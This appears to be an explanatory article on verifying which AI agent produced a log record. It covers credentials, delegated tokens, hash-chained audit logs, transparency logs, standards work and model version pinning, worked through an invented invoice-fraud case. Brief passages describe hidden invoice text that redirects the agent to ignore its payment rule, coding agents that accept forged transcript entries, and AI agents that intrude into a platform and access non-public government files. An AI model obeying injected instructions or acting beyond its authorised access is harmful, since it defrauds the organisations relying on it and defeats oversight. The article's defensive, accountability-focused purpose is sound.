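# Verifying which AI agent produced a record, and why identity claims fail

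## What a record claims about the agent that wrote it

Verifying an AI agent's identity means checking whether the agent named in a record took the recorded action. An agent is a language model together with its instructions, tools, memory and the program that runs them in a loop. The loop turns the model's output into actions, such as sending an email or making a payment. Organisations that run agents keep records of what an agent did, when, and under which name. Besides the name, a record often includes other details about its author, such as an account, configuration, model or version. The name and these details together make up the record's identity claim.

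The claim matters most when an action has caused a loss. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, calls liability perhaps the most compelling reason to identify agents, because somebody has to work out which entities took part, what authority each had and who bears the consequences. For example, Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, a draft submitted to the internet standards body IETF, point out that financial rules require transactions to be attributable and authorised, while ordinary logs typically record only that a payment took place.

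### The parts of an agent

On its own, a language model is a function that maps a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) to a probability distribution over the next token. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) start from this definition when they compare agents with operating systems in *Ring-0 by Default*, and add that such a function has no side effects or lasting state. According to *Phronix* (2026), a paper on how agents learn, a model keeps nothing between calls except what the caller puts back into the prompt.

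The harness is the program around the model. At each step it assembles a prompt from the instructions, the task and the results so far, and sends it to the model. If the reply contains a tool request, such as a database query, the harness checks the agent's permissions, runs the tool, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) uses "harness" more broadly to mean everything in an agent except the model, including the agent's instructions and sampling settings. The narrower sense is more useful for records because the program usually writes them.

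An agent's name therefore refers to a combination of parts. Changing one instruction may make the same model act quite differently, and the same instructions may run on another model. One agent may also use several models at once. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of harness design, describes systems that send planning, coding and verification to different models. For such systems, a single "model" field can be incomplete even when everyone involved is honest.

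Two organisations usually share control over these parts. The operator runs the agent and controls the machine its harness runs on. The provider serves the model over a network interface, or API, and sees only the calls that reach it.

### Who writes the record

In most cases, only the harness writes an agent's record. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, audited the source code of sixteen agent frameworks and found this to be true of all of them. The identity fields therefore hold whatever the operator's software put there. In OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, a logging format still in development, the application supplies the agent's name, description and version. The format also has a field for the provider, with a warning that the value "may differ from the actual model provider". The model contributes only text. If that text includes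 an agent's name, the model may be repeating what the harness put in the prompt, so the name does not independently confirm the agent's identity.

A gateway, a component between the agent and the outside systems it uses, can write a separate record. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes a gateway that intercepts each request, attaches identifiers for the acting agent and the delegation under which it acts, translates the operation into a common vocabulary and writes an entry. The gateway has evidence of the request and its outcome, but not of which model chose the action.

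Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, assume that the provider keeps its own log of each call for a limited period, with the input, output, time, session and account. The provider cannot see the agent's tools, its actions in the world or any processing before the call. Dai and colleagues retrieved a provider's copies of 708 calls, and all of them matched, byte for byte, a log they had kept outside the harness.

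The party an agent acts on also has records, but they often lack a usable name. Chocron and colleagues cite the 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face detected the attack and began to reconstruct the agent's actions, but it had no standard way to tell from the traffic that OpenAI was the company responsible. The attack was attributed to OpenAI only when Hugging Face's investigation converged with OpenAI's own inquiry into anomalies in an evaluation.

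Kühlewind and Birkholz propose that the user, the agent and the outside service each record their own part under shared identifiers, which limits the trust placed in any single point. They also treat the record store as logically distinct from the agent, because an agent that records itself can produce useful data but cannot, by itself, provide non-repudiation. Non-repudiation assures a third party that an author cannot later disown an entry.

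### A disputed payment

An invented case makes the difficulty concrete. A wholesaler runs an agent that compares suppliers' invoices with purchase orders and approves payment of those that match. Version 3.2 of its instructions includes a rule: hold any invoice whose bank details differ from those on file. On 9 June 2026 the harness writes this entry:

```
{"time":      "2026-06-09T14:02:31Z",
 "agent":     "invoice-agent/3.2",
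 "account":   "svc-payables",
 "model":     "M-2026-05",
 "config":    "sha256:7be1...c4",
 "tool":      "approve_payment",
 "args":      {"invoice": "INV-20871",
               "payee_account": "...4417",
               "amount": "EUR 48,200"},
 "signature": "a90d...5f"}
```

The money goes to a bank account that the supplier does not own. In July the supplier demands payment, and the wholesaler's finance director doubts that the agent could have approved the transfer. Finding out whether it was really that agent means answering four questions that need different evidence.

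A record's signature and account name tie it to a credential. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) object in *AI Identity* that current credentials authenticate an agent's "container", such as a running process or a token, but not its model, its instructions or the intent behind its next action. Many copies of one agent may run at the same time, perhaps with the same key, so the signature may not show which copy wrote the record. The account may also belong to a person. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) reports that when an agent makes a call on a user's behalf, systems often log it in a way that can't be distinguished from the user's own action.

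The label "invoice-agent/3.2" declares a configuration, which is a set of instructions, tools and settings, all of which the operator can change. The running system may differ from the declaration. Even a correct declaration is limited evidence, because a configuration can show what an agent could do, but only the record of a run shows what it did (Zhao, 2026, *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*).

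**Which model computed the output?** OpenTelemetry has one field for the model that the harness requested and another for the model that generated the response. The wholesaler's entry has a single field, so an auditor cannot tell whether "M-2026-05" is the model requested or the one that responded. Even with a second field, a harness that calls a remote service has little besides the provider's reply to identify the model that responded.

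**Did the agent behave as that configuration normally does?** A configuration produces a recognisable pattern of outputs and actions. This pattern is its behavioural identity, which is separate from any name or key. Version 3.2 should put an invoice with new bank details on hold, so the approval looks unusual for that version.

Almost any combination of answers is possible. Each row of the table describes a different version of what might have happened on 9 June.

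| What happened | Key in the right hands | Instructions were 3.2 | Model was M-2026-05 | Behaviour normal for 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A former contractor put false bank details on file, then ran a copy of the agent with a copied key | no | yes | yes | yes |
| An engineer deleted the rule about bank details and left the label at 3.2 | yes | no | yes | no |
| The provider served a cheaper model; a clerk had already put false details on file, so either model would have approved | yes | yes | no | yes |
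| The invoice contained hidden text that told the model to ignore the rule | yes | yes | yes | no |
| A clerk put false details on file, and the agent followed its rule | yes | yes | yes | yes |

In the last row, the whole identity claim is true, but the money is still gone. The fourth row shows that odd behaviour doesn't prove an agent is an impostor, because hostile input can redirect a genuine one.

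### What hashes and signatures establish

An auditor can check two fields in the entry mechanically. The value under "config" is a hash, a short string that a public algorithm computes from a file of any length. SHA-256, the algorithm in the example, gives 64 hexadecimal characters. The same file always gives the same hash, changing a single comma gives an unrelated one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same hash. The auditor can take the file that the wholesaler presents as version 3.2, compute its hash and compare it with the recorded value. A match establishes that the harness wrote down this file's hash, but not that it loaded the file before calling the model.

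A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The harness computes the signature from the entry and a private key, which the owner keeps secret. Anyone can check the signature against the entry with the matching public key, and the check fails if even one character of the entry has changed. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) likewise defines a signature as a mark that only the holder of a key can produce but anyone can verify. In its framework, a participant who signs a record commits to the record's accuracy, but the signature does not prove that the action happened.

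A valid signature on the wholesaler's entry is therefore good evidence of which key signed it, but almost no evidence of which model wrote it. It is also no evidence that the log is complete, because a missing entry leaves no signature to check. Sealing a log doesn't make its contents true either. Dai and colleagues made a harness write false entries in 28 runs, and its hash chain, in which each entry contains the hash of the previous one, verified every time.

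### Why one output proves little

Comparing the output itself with what M-2026-05 would have produced seems a more direct test. The obstacle is that a model's output is a random sample. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, the software draws one, and the draw becomes part of the input to the next step. The probability of a whole output *y*, given a prompt *x*, is the product of these steps:

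P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

A model can answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next, and its answer can match another model's. How strongly an output indicates which model produced it depends on how much more probable it is under one model than under the other. Suppose M-2026-05 approves a routine invoice in 97 of 100 attempts and a cheaper model approves it in 94. An approval is then 0.97/0.94, or about 1.03, times as likely under M-2026-05, which is very weak evidence that M-2026-05 produced it.

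Small differences add up over many samples. If a phrase occurs in 30% of M-2026-05's outputs and 10% of the cheaper model's, one occurrence favours M-2026-05 by a factor of 3. Three occurrences in ten independent outputs favour it by only about 4.6, because the seven outputs without the phrase count against it. Thirty in a hundred favour it by more than four million. But the disputed entry contains only one action, and further outputs have to come from the service as it runs in July, which may have changed since 9 June.

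A single output is better evidence against a claim about which model wrote it than for that claim. If M-2026-05 would practically never produce a certain text from the recorded prompt, finding that text in the record is strong evidence that M-2026-05 didn't write it.

Randomness affects the question of behaviour in the same way. An agent that breaks its rule about bank details on one in 500 such invoices will break it about four times in 2,000, even if every part of its identity claim is true.

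### How an identity claim becomes false

The possible causes need separate treatment because evidence that one party produced cannot clear that same party.

A record can be wrong through honest error. The engineer in the table may have forgotten to change the version number. Harnesses also lose entries because of how they are designed. Dai and colleagues found that SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, refuses a reply that contains several tool calls and records neither the reply nor the refusal. In one set of 28 runs, this rule or one other reason for refusal left gaps in 19 records, all of which still looked complete.

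A provider can make a log entry wrong by changing which model answers, even when the harness works correctly. The provider may point a general model name to a newer version, or answer with a fallback, a second model that takes over when the first refuses or is unavailable. A harness that logs only the name it requested will record the same name in either case.

A dishonest operator has far more ways to falsify a record. The wholesaler controls the harness, the signing key and the log, so it could relabel a configuration or write an entry after the loss. Agents also tend to accept a rewritten history. Li and colleagues tested three command-line coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, and each loaded a forged transcript record as a genuine user message when it resumed a session.

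A dishonest provider can serve a different model, perhaps one that is cheaper to run, under the name of the model the customer pays for. The wholesaler may be the victim of this substitution. Its harness receives both the text and the model's name from the provider, so even an honestly kept log will record the false name.

Finally, an outsider may have stolen the key. A copied key produces signatures as valid as the original's, and when a key is shared, more people could have copied it. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys and only 21.9% treat agents as separate identities. Zhao constructs a case in which a mail gateway has a record of four emails from an agent's account, but the agent's signed log contains only three. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that isn't logged, the log may have lost an entry, or a person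 may have used the same account. Zhao does not attribute the fourth email until another record, such as the gateway's own identifier for the sending program, shows who sent it.

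## Credentials and signed logs

A payment system has to check who is making a request before acting on it. An agent's harness passes that check with a credential, which is either a secret or a signed document that the payment system can verify. The simplest credential is an API key, a long random string that the harness sends with each request. Anyone who copies the string can use it, and it works until someone cancels it. Newer credentials expire within minutes or hours and can name both the agent and the person it works for. They are better evidence of who held the key, but little evidence of which model ran.

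### From a running program to a short-lived token

SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, is an open standard for naming running programs. SPIRE is software that issues identity documents in SPIFFE's format. If the wholesaler used both for its invoice agent, the steps would be:

1. An administrator registers the name `spiffe://wholesaler.example/payables/invoice-agent` and lists the properties a program must have to receive it, such as the machine it runs on, its system account and the hash of its program file.
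2. The harness starts and requests an identity.
3. SPIRE reads the harness's properties from the operating system, so it does not depend on the harness's own description, and compares them with the list.
4. If they match, SPIRE issues a document containing the name, a public key, an expiry time and SPIRE's signature. The harness also receives the matching private key.
5. SPIRE issues a replacement before the document expires, often within an hour.

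To identify itself to another service, the harness presents the document and signs fresh data from the connection with the private key, so a copy of the document is useless without the key.

SPIRE's check covers only part of an agent. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish between the identities of a model (its trained weights), an agent (its instructions and tools) and a workload (one running process). SPIRE's document identifies the workload. If the harness loads its instructions from a database after it starts, an engineer can delete the rule about bank details without changing anything SPIRE measures, so the agent keeps its name. The wholesaler's copy of SPIRE also can't measure the model, which runs on the provider's machines.

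The harness then presents its identity document to an authorisation server, which determines what the agent may do. The server returns an access token, a signed file that lists the holder's name, the service it may use, the permitted actions and an expiry time. The payment system checks the server's signature and the expiry time before it acts.

### Naming the agent beside the user

Many agents skip these steps and borrow a person's login. A clerk signs in, the harness receives the clerk's token, and the payment system reads the clerk's name from it. The payment system's log contains the same entry whether the clerk clicked "approve" or the agent called `approve_payment`. *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, the OpenID Foundation's October 2025 whitepaper, calls the result a "black hole for accountability". It says systems "often" log agents' calls this way but gives no count.

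Its remedy is a delegated token. Under an existing internet standard called Token Exchange, the harness sends the authorisation server both the clerk's token and its own identity document. The server checks them and issues a new token:

```
{"iss":   "https://login.wholesaler.example",
 "sub":   "clerk-17",
 "act":   {"sub": "spiffe://wholesaler.example/payables/invoice-agent"},
 "aud":   "https://payments.wholesaler.example",
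 "scope": "payments.approve",
 "iat":   1781013600,
 "exp":   1781013900}
```

The "sub" field names the clerk, on whose authority the agent acts, and "act" (short for actor) names the agent. The last two fields are the times of issue and expiry in seconds since 1970. This token is valid from 14:00 to 14:05 on 9 June 2026, which covers the disputed approval at 14:02:31.

With both names, the payment system can also give the agent less authority than the clerk, for example by setting a lower payment limit. Help Net Security's *Traefik Labs brings independent verification to AI agent governance* (2026) describes a commercial gateway that uses a similar exchange. Traefik Labs told the outlet that it had run the exchange end to end with two identity systems, one of which an organisation can host itself.

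The agent's name can still be missing from the log. The payment system may record "sub" but not "act". An older system may accept only an API key, so a gateway has to swap the delegated token for that key. The whitepaper recommends this swap for connecting to older software, but the gateway's log is then the only place where the agent and the payment appear together. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used way of connecting agents to tools, has a similar gap. It covers how an agent proves its identity to a tool server, but has not fully standardised how that server proves the agent's identity to the system behind the tool.

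Longer chains of delegation are harder to check. If the invoice agent hands part of its task to a second agent, the token can contain one "act" field inside another. Under Token Exchange, services should base access decisions on the current actor and treat earlier ones as information only. *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026), a draft proposal, objects that ordinary tokens have permissions that are fixed when they are issued. Often only the issuer's policy prevents a later agent from receiving more authority than an earlier one, and an outside service cannot verify this from the token.

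The evidence is weaker still when an agent sends a request to another organisation. SPIRE can verify which program is running because the wholesaler controls the machines and can inspect them. A supplier that receives the request can verify the signature but has to trust the wholesaler's account of what was running.

Even a perfect delegated token does not prove which model the agent is running. The whitepaper describes tokens with extra fields for the agent's model, provider and version. Unless the authorisation server has independent evidence, it can only copy "M-2026-05" from a registration form or from the harness. The server then signs a model name it has not verified, so the name is still only a declaration.

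### Agent Cards

Agents from different organisations also need a way to find each other. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google introduced, uses a public file called an Agent Card, which each organisation writes for its own agent. The card lists the agent's name, provider, network address, skills and accepted forms of login.

A card can include a digital signature. According to Otsuka and colleagues, the signature protects the card's integrity, while A2A leaves identity and authorisation decisions to other protocols. An impostor could therefore copy the wholesaler's card, change the network address and sign the result with a new key, and the signature would verify. A reader would notice the fraud only if they knew the wholesaler's real key or web domain from another source.

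Even a genuine card may not match the agent that produced a record. A sentence stating that the agent puts invoices with changed bank details on hold will stay on the card after an engineer deletes that rule. An auditor who downloads the card in July also sees July's description, unless someone kept a copy from June. Otsuka and colleagues point out the same limit in model cards, which developers publish to describe a model's training and intended use. A model card gives no cryptographic guarantee that the model in service matches the description.

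Automatic registration can be even weaker. MCP has allowed any program to register with a server and receive credentials. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* warns that such a public registration page creates anonymous clients, with no link to a developer or an accountable organisation. These clients can then pass every later login check under a name they supplied themselves.

### A three-entry log

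Credentials identify a caller when it makes a request. An auditor who reviews the request later also needs a record that nobody has changed since. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a log format for this purpose, designed partly around the EU AI Act's logging requirement. Each entry contains the hash of the previous entry and may contain a signature.

The wholesaler's log could look like this, with fewer fields than Sharif requires and with invented, shortened hashes and signatures:

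```
ENTRY 1
  time       2026-06-09T14:02:11Z
  agent      invoice-agent/3.2
  action     read_invoice INV-20871
  result     EUR 48,200, pay to account ...4417
  prev_hash  null
  signature  5d02...
  (hash of entry 1: 3c9e...)

ENTRY 2
  time       2026-06-09T14:02:24Z
  agent      invoice-agent/3.2
  action     look_up_supplier
  result     account on file ...4417
  prev_hash  3c9e...
  signature  e817...
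  (hash of entry 2: b41f...)

ENTRY 3
  time       2026-06-09T14:02:31Z
  agent      invoice-agent/3.2
  action     approve_payment INV-20871
  result     accepted
  prev_hash  b41f...
  signature  a90d...
  (hash of entry 3: 70da...)
```

If H is the hash function and hᵢ the hash of entry i, the chain is:

h₁ = H(entry 1)
h₂ = H(entry 2, including h₁)
h₃ = H(entry 3, including h₂)

The last hash therefore depends on every character in all three entries. The same data can be written with different spacing or field order, which would change the hash. Sharif requires a standard layout so that two programs that correctly hash the same data get the same value.

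Suppose someone edits entry 2 in July, changing the account on file from ...4417 to ...9035. The log would then appear to show that the agent saw a mismatch and paid anyway. The edited entry has a new hash, perhaps 08c7, but entry 3 still contains b41f, so the chain breaks. The signature on entry 2 fails as well. Replacing b41f with 08c7 repairs the link but changes entry 3, so the signature on entry 3 fails too. The editor cannot produce new signatures without the private key.

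Signatures reveal an edited entry but not a deleted one. If someone deletes entry 2 from a three-entry log, the other two entries still have valid signatures. The hash chain reveals the deletion because entry 3 contains the hash of the missing entry.

A fourth action that the harness never logged has no such effect. Suppose that at 14:02:17 the agent called `update_supplier` and changed the account on file from ...9035 to ...4417. That call would explain the whole loss, because the look-up seven seconds later returned the fraudulent account and found no mismatch. A bug may have stopped the harness from logging the call, or the call may have taken a route the harness doesn't record. Either way, the last written entry at 14:02:24 is still entry 1, so the harness puts 3c9e into entry 2, both links match, and all three signatures verify.

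A hash chain can establish a log's integrity, meaning that nobody has changed the written entries. The log's completeness, meaning that every action has an entry, depends on how the harness records actions. Numbering the entries wouldn't reveal an unrecorded action, because the harness would give the next number to the next entry it wrote, leaving no gap.

The end of a log needs its own protection because removing entry 3 from a three-entry log leaves a valid chain of two entries. Sharif's format ends each session with a closing entry, so an auditor can see if a log stops too early. Someone with the signing key could still remove entry 3 and write a new closing entry after entry 2.

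Sharif also tries to reduce missing entries by changing when the harness writes to the log. For systems that the EU AI Act classifies as high-risk, the draft requires the harness to write an entry before any action that changes something outside the agent. If the harness crashes just after making a payment, the log will already contain the decision to allow it. The rule doesn't help when a call bypasses the harness.

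### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature on entry 3 proves that someone or something with access to the private key signed those exact bytes. The identity document links the key to the name "invoice-agent", so the auditor can also conclude that a program with the registered properties received the key, but needs other evidence to conclude anything more.

The signature does not prove that the payment happened. In Sharif's format, an entry written before an action can have the outcome "success", which then means only that the agent had permission to proceed. The payment system and the bank have better evidence that money moved.

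The signature also doesn't establish which model ran. Sharif's format requires the agent's identifier and version, but the model's identifier is optional. It also requires a "trust level", from L0, for an agent without cryptographic identity, to L4, for full mutual authentication with continuous monitoring. The component that writes the entry also sets this level, so an auditor has to check it against the login records.

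The time in an entry comes from the signer's own clock. An outside timestamping service can provide a better one. It receives the entry's hash, adds the time from its own clock and signs both. A timestamp of 14:02:32 on entry 3 would prove that the entry existed by then, so nobody could have invented it in July. It would not prove that the entry is true, because a false entry written a second earlier could have received the same timestamp.

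Short-lived keys make outside timestamps more important. The identity document from 9 June will have expired long before the auditor opens the case, so the auditor can check the signature only if somebody saved a copy. A person who later obtains the old private key can sign a new entry and date it 9 June. Without an outside timestamp, the forged entry looks as old as a genuine one.

### Shared accounts and stolen keys

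A signature is most useful when only one agent can produce it. If four agents and a nightly script all sign as "svc-payables", a valid signature doesn't show which of the five produced the record. Infosecurity Magazine's *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer About Every AI Agent* recommends giving each agent a unique identity, a named owner, an approval record and a list of its credentials. In Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do*, Marie Eichholtzer of the World Bank similarly recommends that agents used for government services have their own time-limited credentials and never use a citizen's login.

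People can undo this separation by giving an agent their own password. *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* (Biometric Update, 2026) reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) listed this kind of oversharing among the problems it was already seeing in August 2026.

A separate identity for each agent may also not be enough to tell copies apart when many run at once under one name. Flanagan reports that two standards groups discussed this problem in November 2026, because login systems have not always distinguished a piece of software from one running instance of it. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose that an agent sign its records with a key bound to its own workload credential, and never with a long-lived shared key. An auditor can then tell the copies apart if each has its own key and someone recorded which copy had which key.

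Other measures protect against theft. An ordinary access token is a bearer token, which works for anyone who has it. A five-minute lifetime limits the damage. If the wholesaler's token expires at 14:05, a thief who copies it at 14:02 can use it for only three minutes. The authorisation server can also bind a token to a private key, so that the caller has to sign each request as well as show the token. A thief who finds such a token in a log file can't use it without the key. Keeping the private key in a hardware chip makes it much harder to copy.

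None of these measures stops an intruder who controls the harness while it is running. The intruder doesn't need to copy the key, because the harness will sign requests on demand and SPIRE will keep renewing the harness's identity. The resulting records have valid signatures from the right program on the right machine.

After a theft, the wholesaler can cancel the agent's credentials. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* advises removing the whole identity from every connected system, because cancelling only the current credentials would leave the account and its permissions in place. Cancellation protects only future transactions. If the thief copied a key on 5 June and the wholesaler noticed on 20 June, every signature from those fifteen days is in doubt, including the one on the disputed payment. The wholesaler then needs other records to show which requests came from the real agent.

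### When the suspect holds the key

The supplier may suspect the wholesaler itself, which could write three new entries in July, compute new hashes and sign everything again. The false log would pass every check described so far, so the remedies all rely on evidence from someone other than the wholesaler.

Kühlewind and Birkholz describe one remedy, an auditing service that is separate from the agent and signs records with its own key. Tools and outside services would also record each request as they received it, without relying on the agent's report. If the wholesaler's supplier database worked this way, it would have its own entry for the missing `update_supplier` call. Nominal separation may not be enough, because a manager who controls both the agent and the auditing service can falsify both, a threat that Kühlewind and Birkholz call recorder collusion. A separate gateway would also miss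 any traffic that doesn't pass through it.

Another remedy is to leave a checkpoint with an outsider. If the wholesaler sends the latest hash, 70da, to an independent firm every evening, the wholesaler cannot later change any of the three entries without producing a hash that differs from the firm's copy. The firm needs only the full 32-byte hash and doesn't have to see the invoices.

A transparency log does the same job for large numbers of records. It hashes every record, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one value, the root, remains. Each round halves the number of values, so a log of 1,048,576 records (2²⁰) takes 20 rounds. To prove that a record is in the log, the log's operator supplies the 20 neighbouring hashes along the path to the root. The auditor recomputes the path and compares the result with the root that outside witnesses signed. The witnesses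 also check that each new root extends the previous one without changing older records. If witnesses and auditors compare roots, the operator can't show one history to the auditor and another to the supplier.

The gateway in Help Net Security's article works this way, sending fingerprints of its logs to a transparency log while the original entries stay in storage the customer controls. Traefik Labs, the vendor, says separately administered witnesses can expose a rewritten or shortened history even when the operator has the signing key. This claim comes from a product announcement, not an independent test, and it covers only "previously witnessed history". If the wholesaler falsifies entry 2 at 15:00 and the witness signs the next checkpoint at 18:00, the checkpoint protects the false version.

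The most informative remedy is for the user, the agent and the outside service to each sign their own record. This extends the separate records that Kühlewind and Birkholz propose. Their design also keeps a record of each delegation of authority, which later participants may extend but not shorten or reorder. An auditor can compare the records and look for actions that appear in one but not another.

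The comparison works only for actions that reach a participant who keeps a log. An agent that reads a local file may leave no outside trace. A participant can also lie, or delete its records before anyone asks for them. Infosecurity Magazine describes an OpenAI agent that accessed non-public files on an Australian government portal on 18 June 2026. Services Australia, the agency responsible, received no notice until 10 September, 84 days later. An organisation that kept its access logs for 60 days would by then have deleted the records needed for the comparison.

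*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* distinguishes agents under one organisation's control, agents that several organisations run under agreed rules, and agents on the open internet, where no central authority governs them. Records are easiest to require in the first setting, but they are also least independent there, because the organisation that orders its systems to keep them can also alter them. Several organisations can check each other if their agreement requires compatible logs. On the open internet, no party can count on another having kept a log.

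The table applies the remedies to the wholesaler's log. It assumes an honest outside witness that signs a checkpoint at 18:00 on 9 June.

| What went wrong | Chain and wholesaler's signatures | Outside checkpoint | Logs of the supplier database and payment system |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider without the key edits entry 2 in July | detected | detected | detected if the database logged the look-up |
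| The wholesaler rewrites entry 2 in July and signs again | not detected | detected | detected if the database logged the look-up |
| The wholesaler removes entry 3 in July | not detected | detected | detected if the payment system logged the approval |
| The wholesaler falsifies entry 2 before 18:00 on 9 June | not detected | not detected | detected if the database logged the look-up |
| The harness never records `update_supplier` | not detected | not detected | detected if the database logged the update |
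| The log contains the wrong model name | not detected | not detected | not detected |

The last row is the same in every column because neither the witness nor the outside systems observe the model.

### Where the standards stand

Much of the work on agent credentials takes place at the IETF, where anyone may submit a proposal, known as an Internet-Draft. A draft expires after six months unless its authors update it, and the IETF allows others to cite it only as work in progress. Finished documents become RFCs. A file name that starts with "draft-ietf-" and a group's name means that a working group has adopted the draft, although the group may still change or abandon it. If an author's name follows "draft-" instead, the draft is an individual submission and has no standing at the IETF.

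Kühlewind and Birkholz list the work their proposal builds on. The table sorts part of that list, as it stood in May 2026, together with the individual drafts discussed above.

| Standing | Documents | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| RFC | OAuth 2.0, Token Exchange, DPoP | access tokens, the "act" field, tokens bound to a key |
| Working-group draft | WIMSE architecture, identifiers and credentials | identity for running programs |
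| Working-group draft | OAuth identity assertion grant, SPIFFE client authentication | delegated access, use of SPIFFE documents at login |
| Working-group draft | SCITT architecture | transparency logs for signed statements |
| Individual draft | Kühlewind and Birkholz | an audit architecture for agents |
| Individual draft | Sharif | a log format for agents |
| Individual draft | *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* | authority that passes between organisations |

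Standards for credentials are well ahead of standards for logs. Organisations can already build delegated tokens on published standards, and two working groups, OAuth and WIMSE, are extending them. The proposals for agent audit records are individual drafts. Sharif's draft of August 2026 is labelled "Standards Track", but the label reflects the author's intention, not a decision by the IETF. AIMS, a broader individual draft on agent identity, combines existing standards into one architecture, but Otsuka and colleagues found in April 2026 that its security sections were still unfinished.

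On 6 July 2026, the IETF declined a request for a "birds of a feather" session, a meeting at which participants discuss whether a new working group is needed. In the request, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) proposed work on a common data model for audit records and a way to pass identifiers between services, so that auditors could connect a user's intent with the resulting actions. The request listed six existing groups with overlapping technology. In a mailing-list exchange, *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter* (2026), Thomas Fossati also raised "quite a lot of overlap" with WIMSE and OAuth, among others.

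Flanagan reports that the session took place at the next opportunity, IETF 127 in San Francisco in November 2026. After such a session, the IETF's leadership still has to approve a charter before a working group exists, and a draft has no standing until a group adopts it. Flanagan also raises a privacy objection to the wider project. Identifiers that let an auditor follow an agent across services could also let those services follow the person behind it, and could reveal what that person wanted as well as what they did.

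NIST is at an earlier stage. In February 2026 its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, and sought comments by 2 April on how organisations identify and authorise agents, and on auditing and non-repudiation. NIST received about 650 responses, according to Biometric Update. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads its identity programme, said respondents disagreed about whether to adapt existing standards or design new ones, though more favoured adapting. NIST intends to begin with baseline requirements for identifying agents, distinguishing them from people and establishing who delegated authority to them.

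By mid-November, NIST had published a summary of the comments and was accepting further feedback on a rolling basis. Its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, which uses "SI" for "Super Intelligence", still listed a draft project description as a future step. An auditor can compare the tokens in the wholesaler's log with published RFCs, but has no finished guideline from this project and no IETF standard for agent audit records to use in judging the log itself.

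## Version pinning and model fallback

The model name in a record is only as precise as the provider's rules for using it. In the wholesaler's entry, "M-2026-05" could refer to one fixed set of trained weights, or to whichever version the provider considered current on 9 June. An operator who wants the name to have one meaning can use a version pin, a request for a single fixed version of a model.

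### Moving names and fixed snapshots

A snapshot is a fixed, separately named version of a model. An alias is a name that the provider can point to different snapshots over time. In *Where can I check the model alias updates?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer noted that the alias `gpt-4o` pointed to the snapshot `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` and asked when that had started. Another user replied with a list of aliases and their snapshots. Such a list shows only where the aliases pointed on the day it was compiled, so an auditor with an old record still needs to find out where the alias pointed on the day of the record.

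Some aliases switch to new model versions often. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists updates to `chat-latest`, the name for the newest model in ChatGPT, on 24 June, 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026. If the wholesaler's agent had requested `chat-latest` on 9 June, an auditor who tested the same name in July would have reached a different version.

A model name without a date can be either a fixed snapshot or an alias. According to *Model IDs and versioning*, Anthropic dropped dates from its model names with the Claude 4.6 generation, but `claude-sonnet-4-6` still refers to one fixed snapshot, and any updated version gets a new name. `claude-sonnet-4-5`, however, is an alias for the newest dated snapshot of an older model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists the undated `gpt-6-astra` as a snapshot, while `gpt-5.6` is an alias that sends requests to `gpt-5.6-sol`.

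The table compares these commitments with those on Google's list of Gemini models, as it stood in July 2026.

| Name | Type | What the provider commits to |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI `gpt-6-astra` | snapshot | one version, with consistent performance and behaviour |
| OpenAI `chat-latest` | alias | regular updates |
| Anthropic `claude-sonnet-4-6` | snapshot | the same weights and configuration for as long as the name exists |
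| Anthropic `claude-sonnet-4-5` | alias | the newest dated snapshot of that version |
| Google `gemini-3.5-flash` | stable | a specific model that "usually" doesn't change |
| Google `gemini-2.5-flash-preview-09-2025` | preview | at least two weeks' notice of deprecation |
| Google `gemini-flash-latest` | alias | the newest release, with two weeks' notice by email before a change |

OpenAI's wording goes furthest because it covers behaviour as well as the version, but its changelog contains an exception. On 25 September 2026, OpenAI fixed a fault in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna encoded images. Both models kept their names, and OpenAI advised customers who send images to run their evaluations again. An invoice agent could have misread a bank account number in a scan on 24 September and read the same scan correctly two days later, and both records would show the same model name.

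Anthropic promises less and states the limits more clearly. It keeps the weights fixed but may change the request router, the safety classifiers and the software that picks each token. It tells customers that if a model behaves differently under the same name, the most likely cause is an infrastructure update.

### What a model pin leaves free

Providers run a model's weights using serving software, which divides the calculation among chips and selects each token from the probabilities that the model assigns. Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Amazon, NVIDIA and Google, and each kind needs its own optimisations. The same snapshot can therefore run through different code depending on where a request arrives.

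Numerical precision can also vary. Claude calculates next-token probabilities in bf16, a 16-bit format in which neighbouring values between 0.25 and 0.5 are about 0.002 apart. If "approve" has a probability of 0.4012 and "hold" has 0.4009, both round to 0.4004 in bf16 and tie, but in a 32-bit format "approve" is ahead. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a fault in which some steps ran in 16 bits and others in 32, so they ranked the tokens differently and the most probable token was sometimes dropped.

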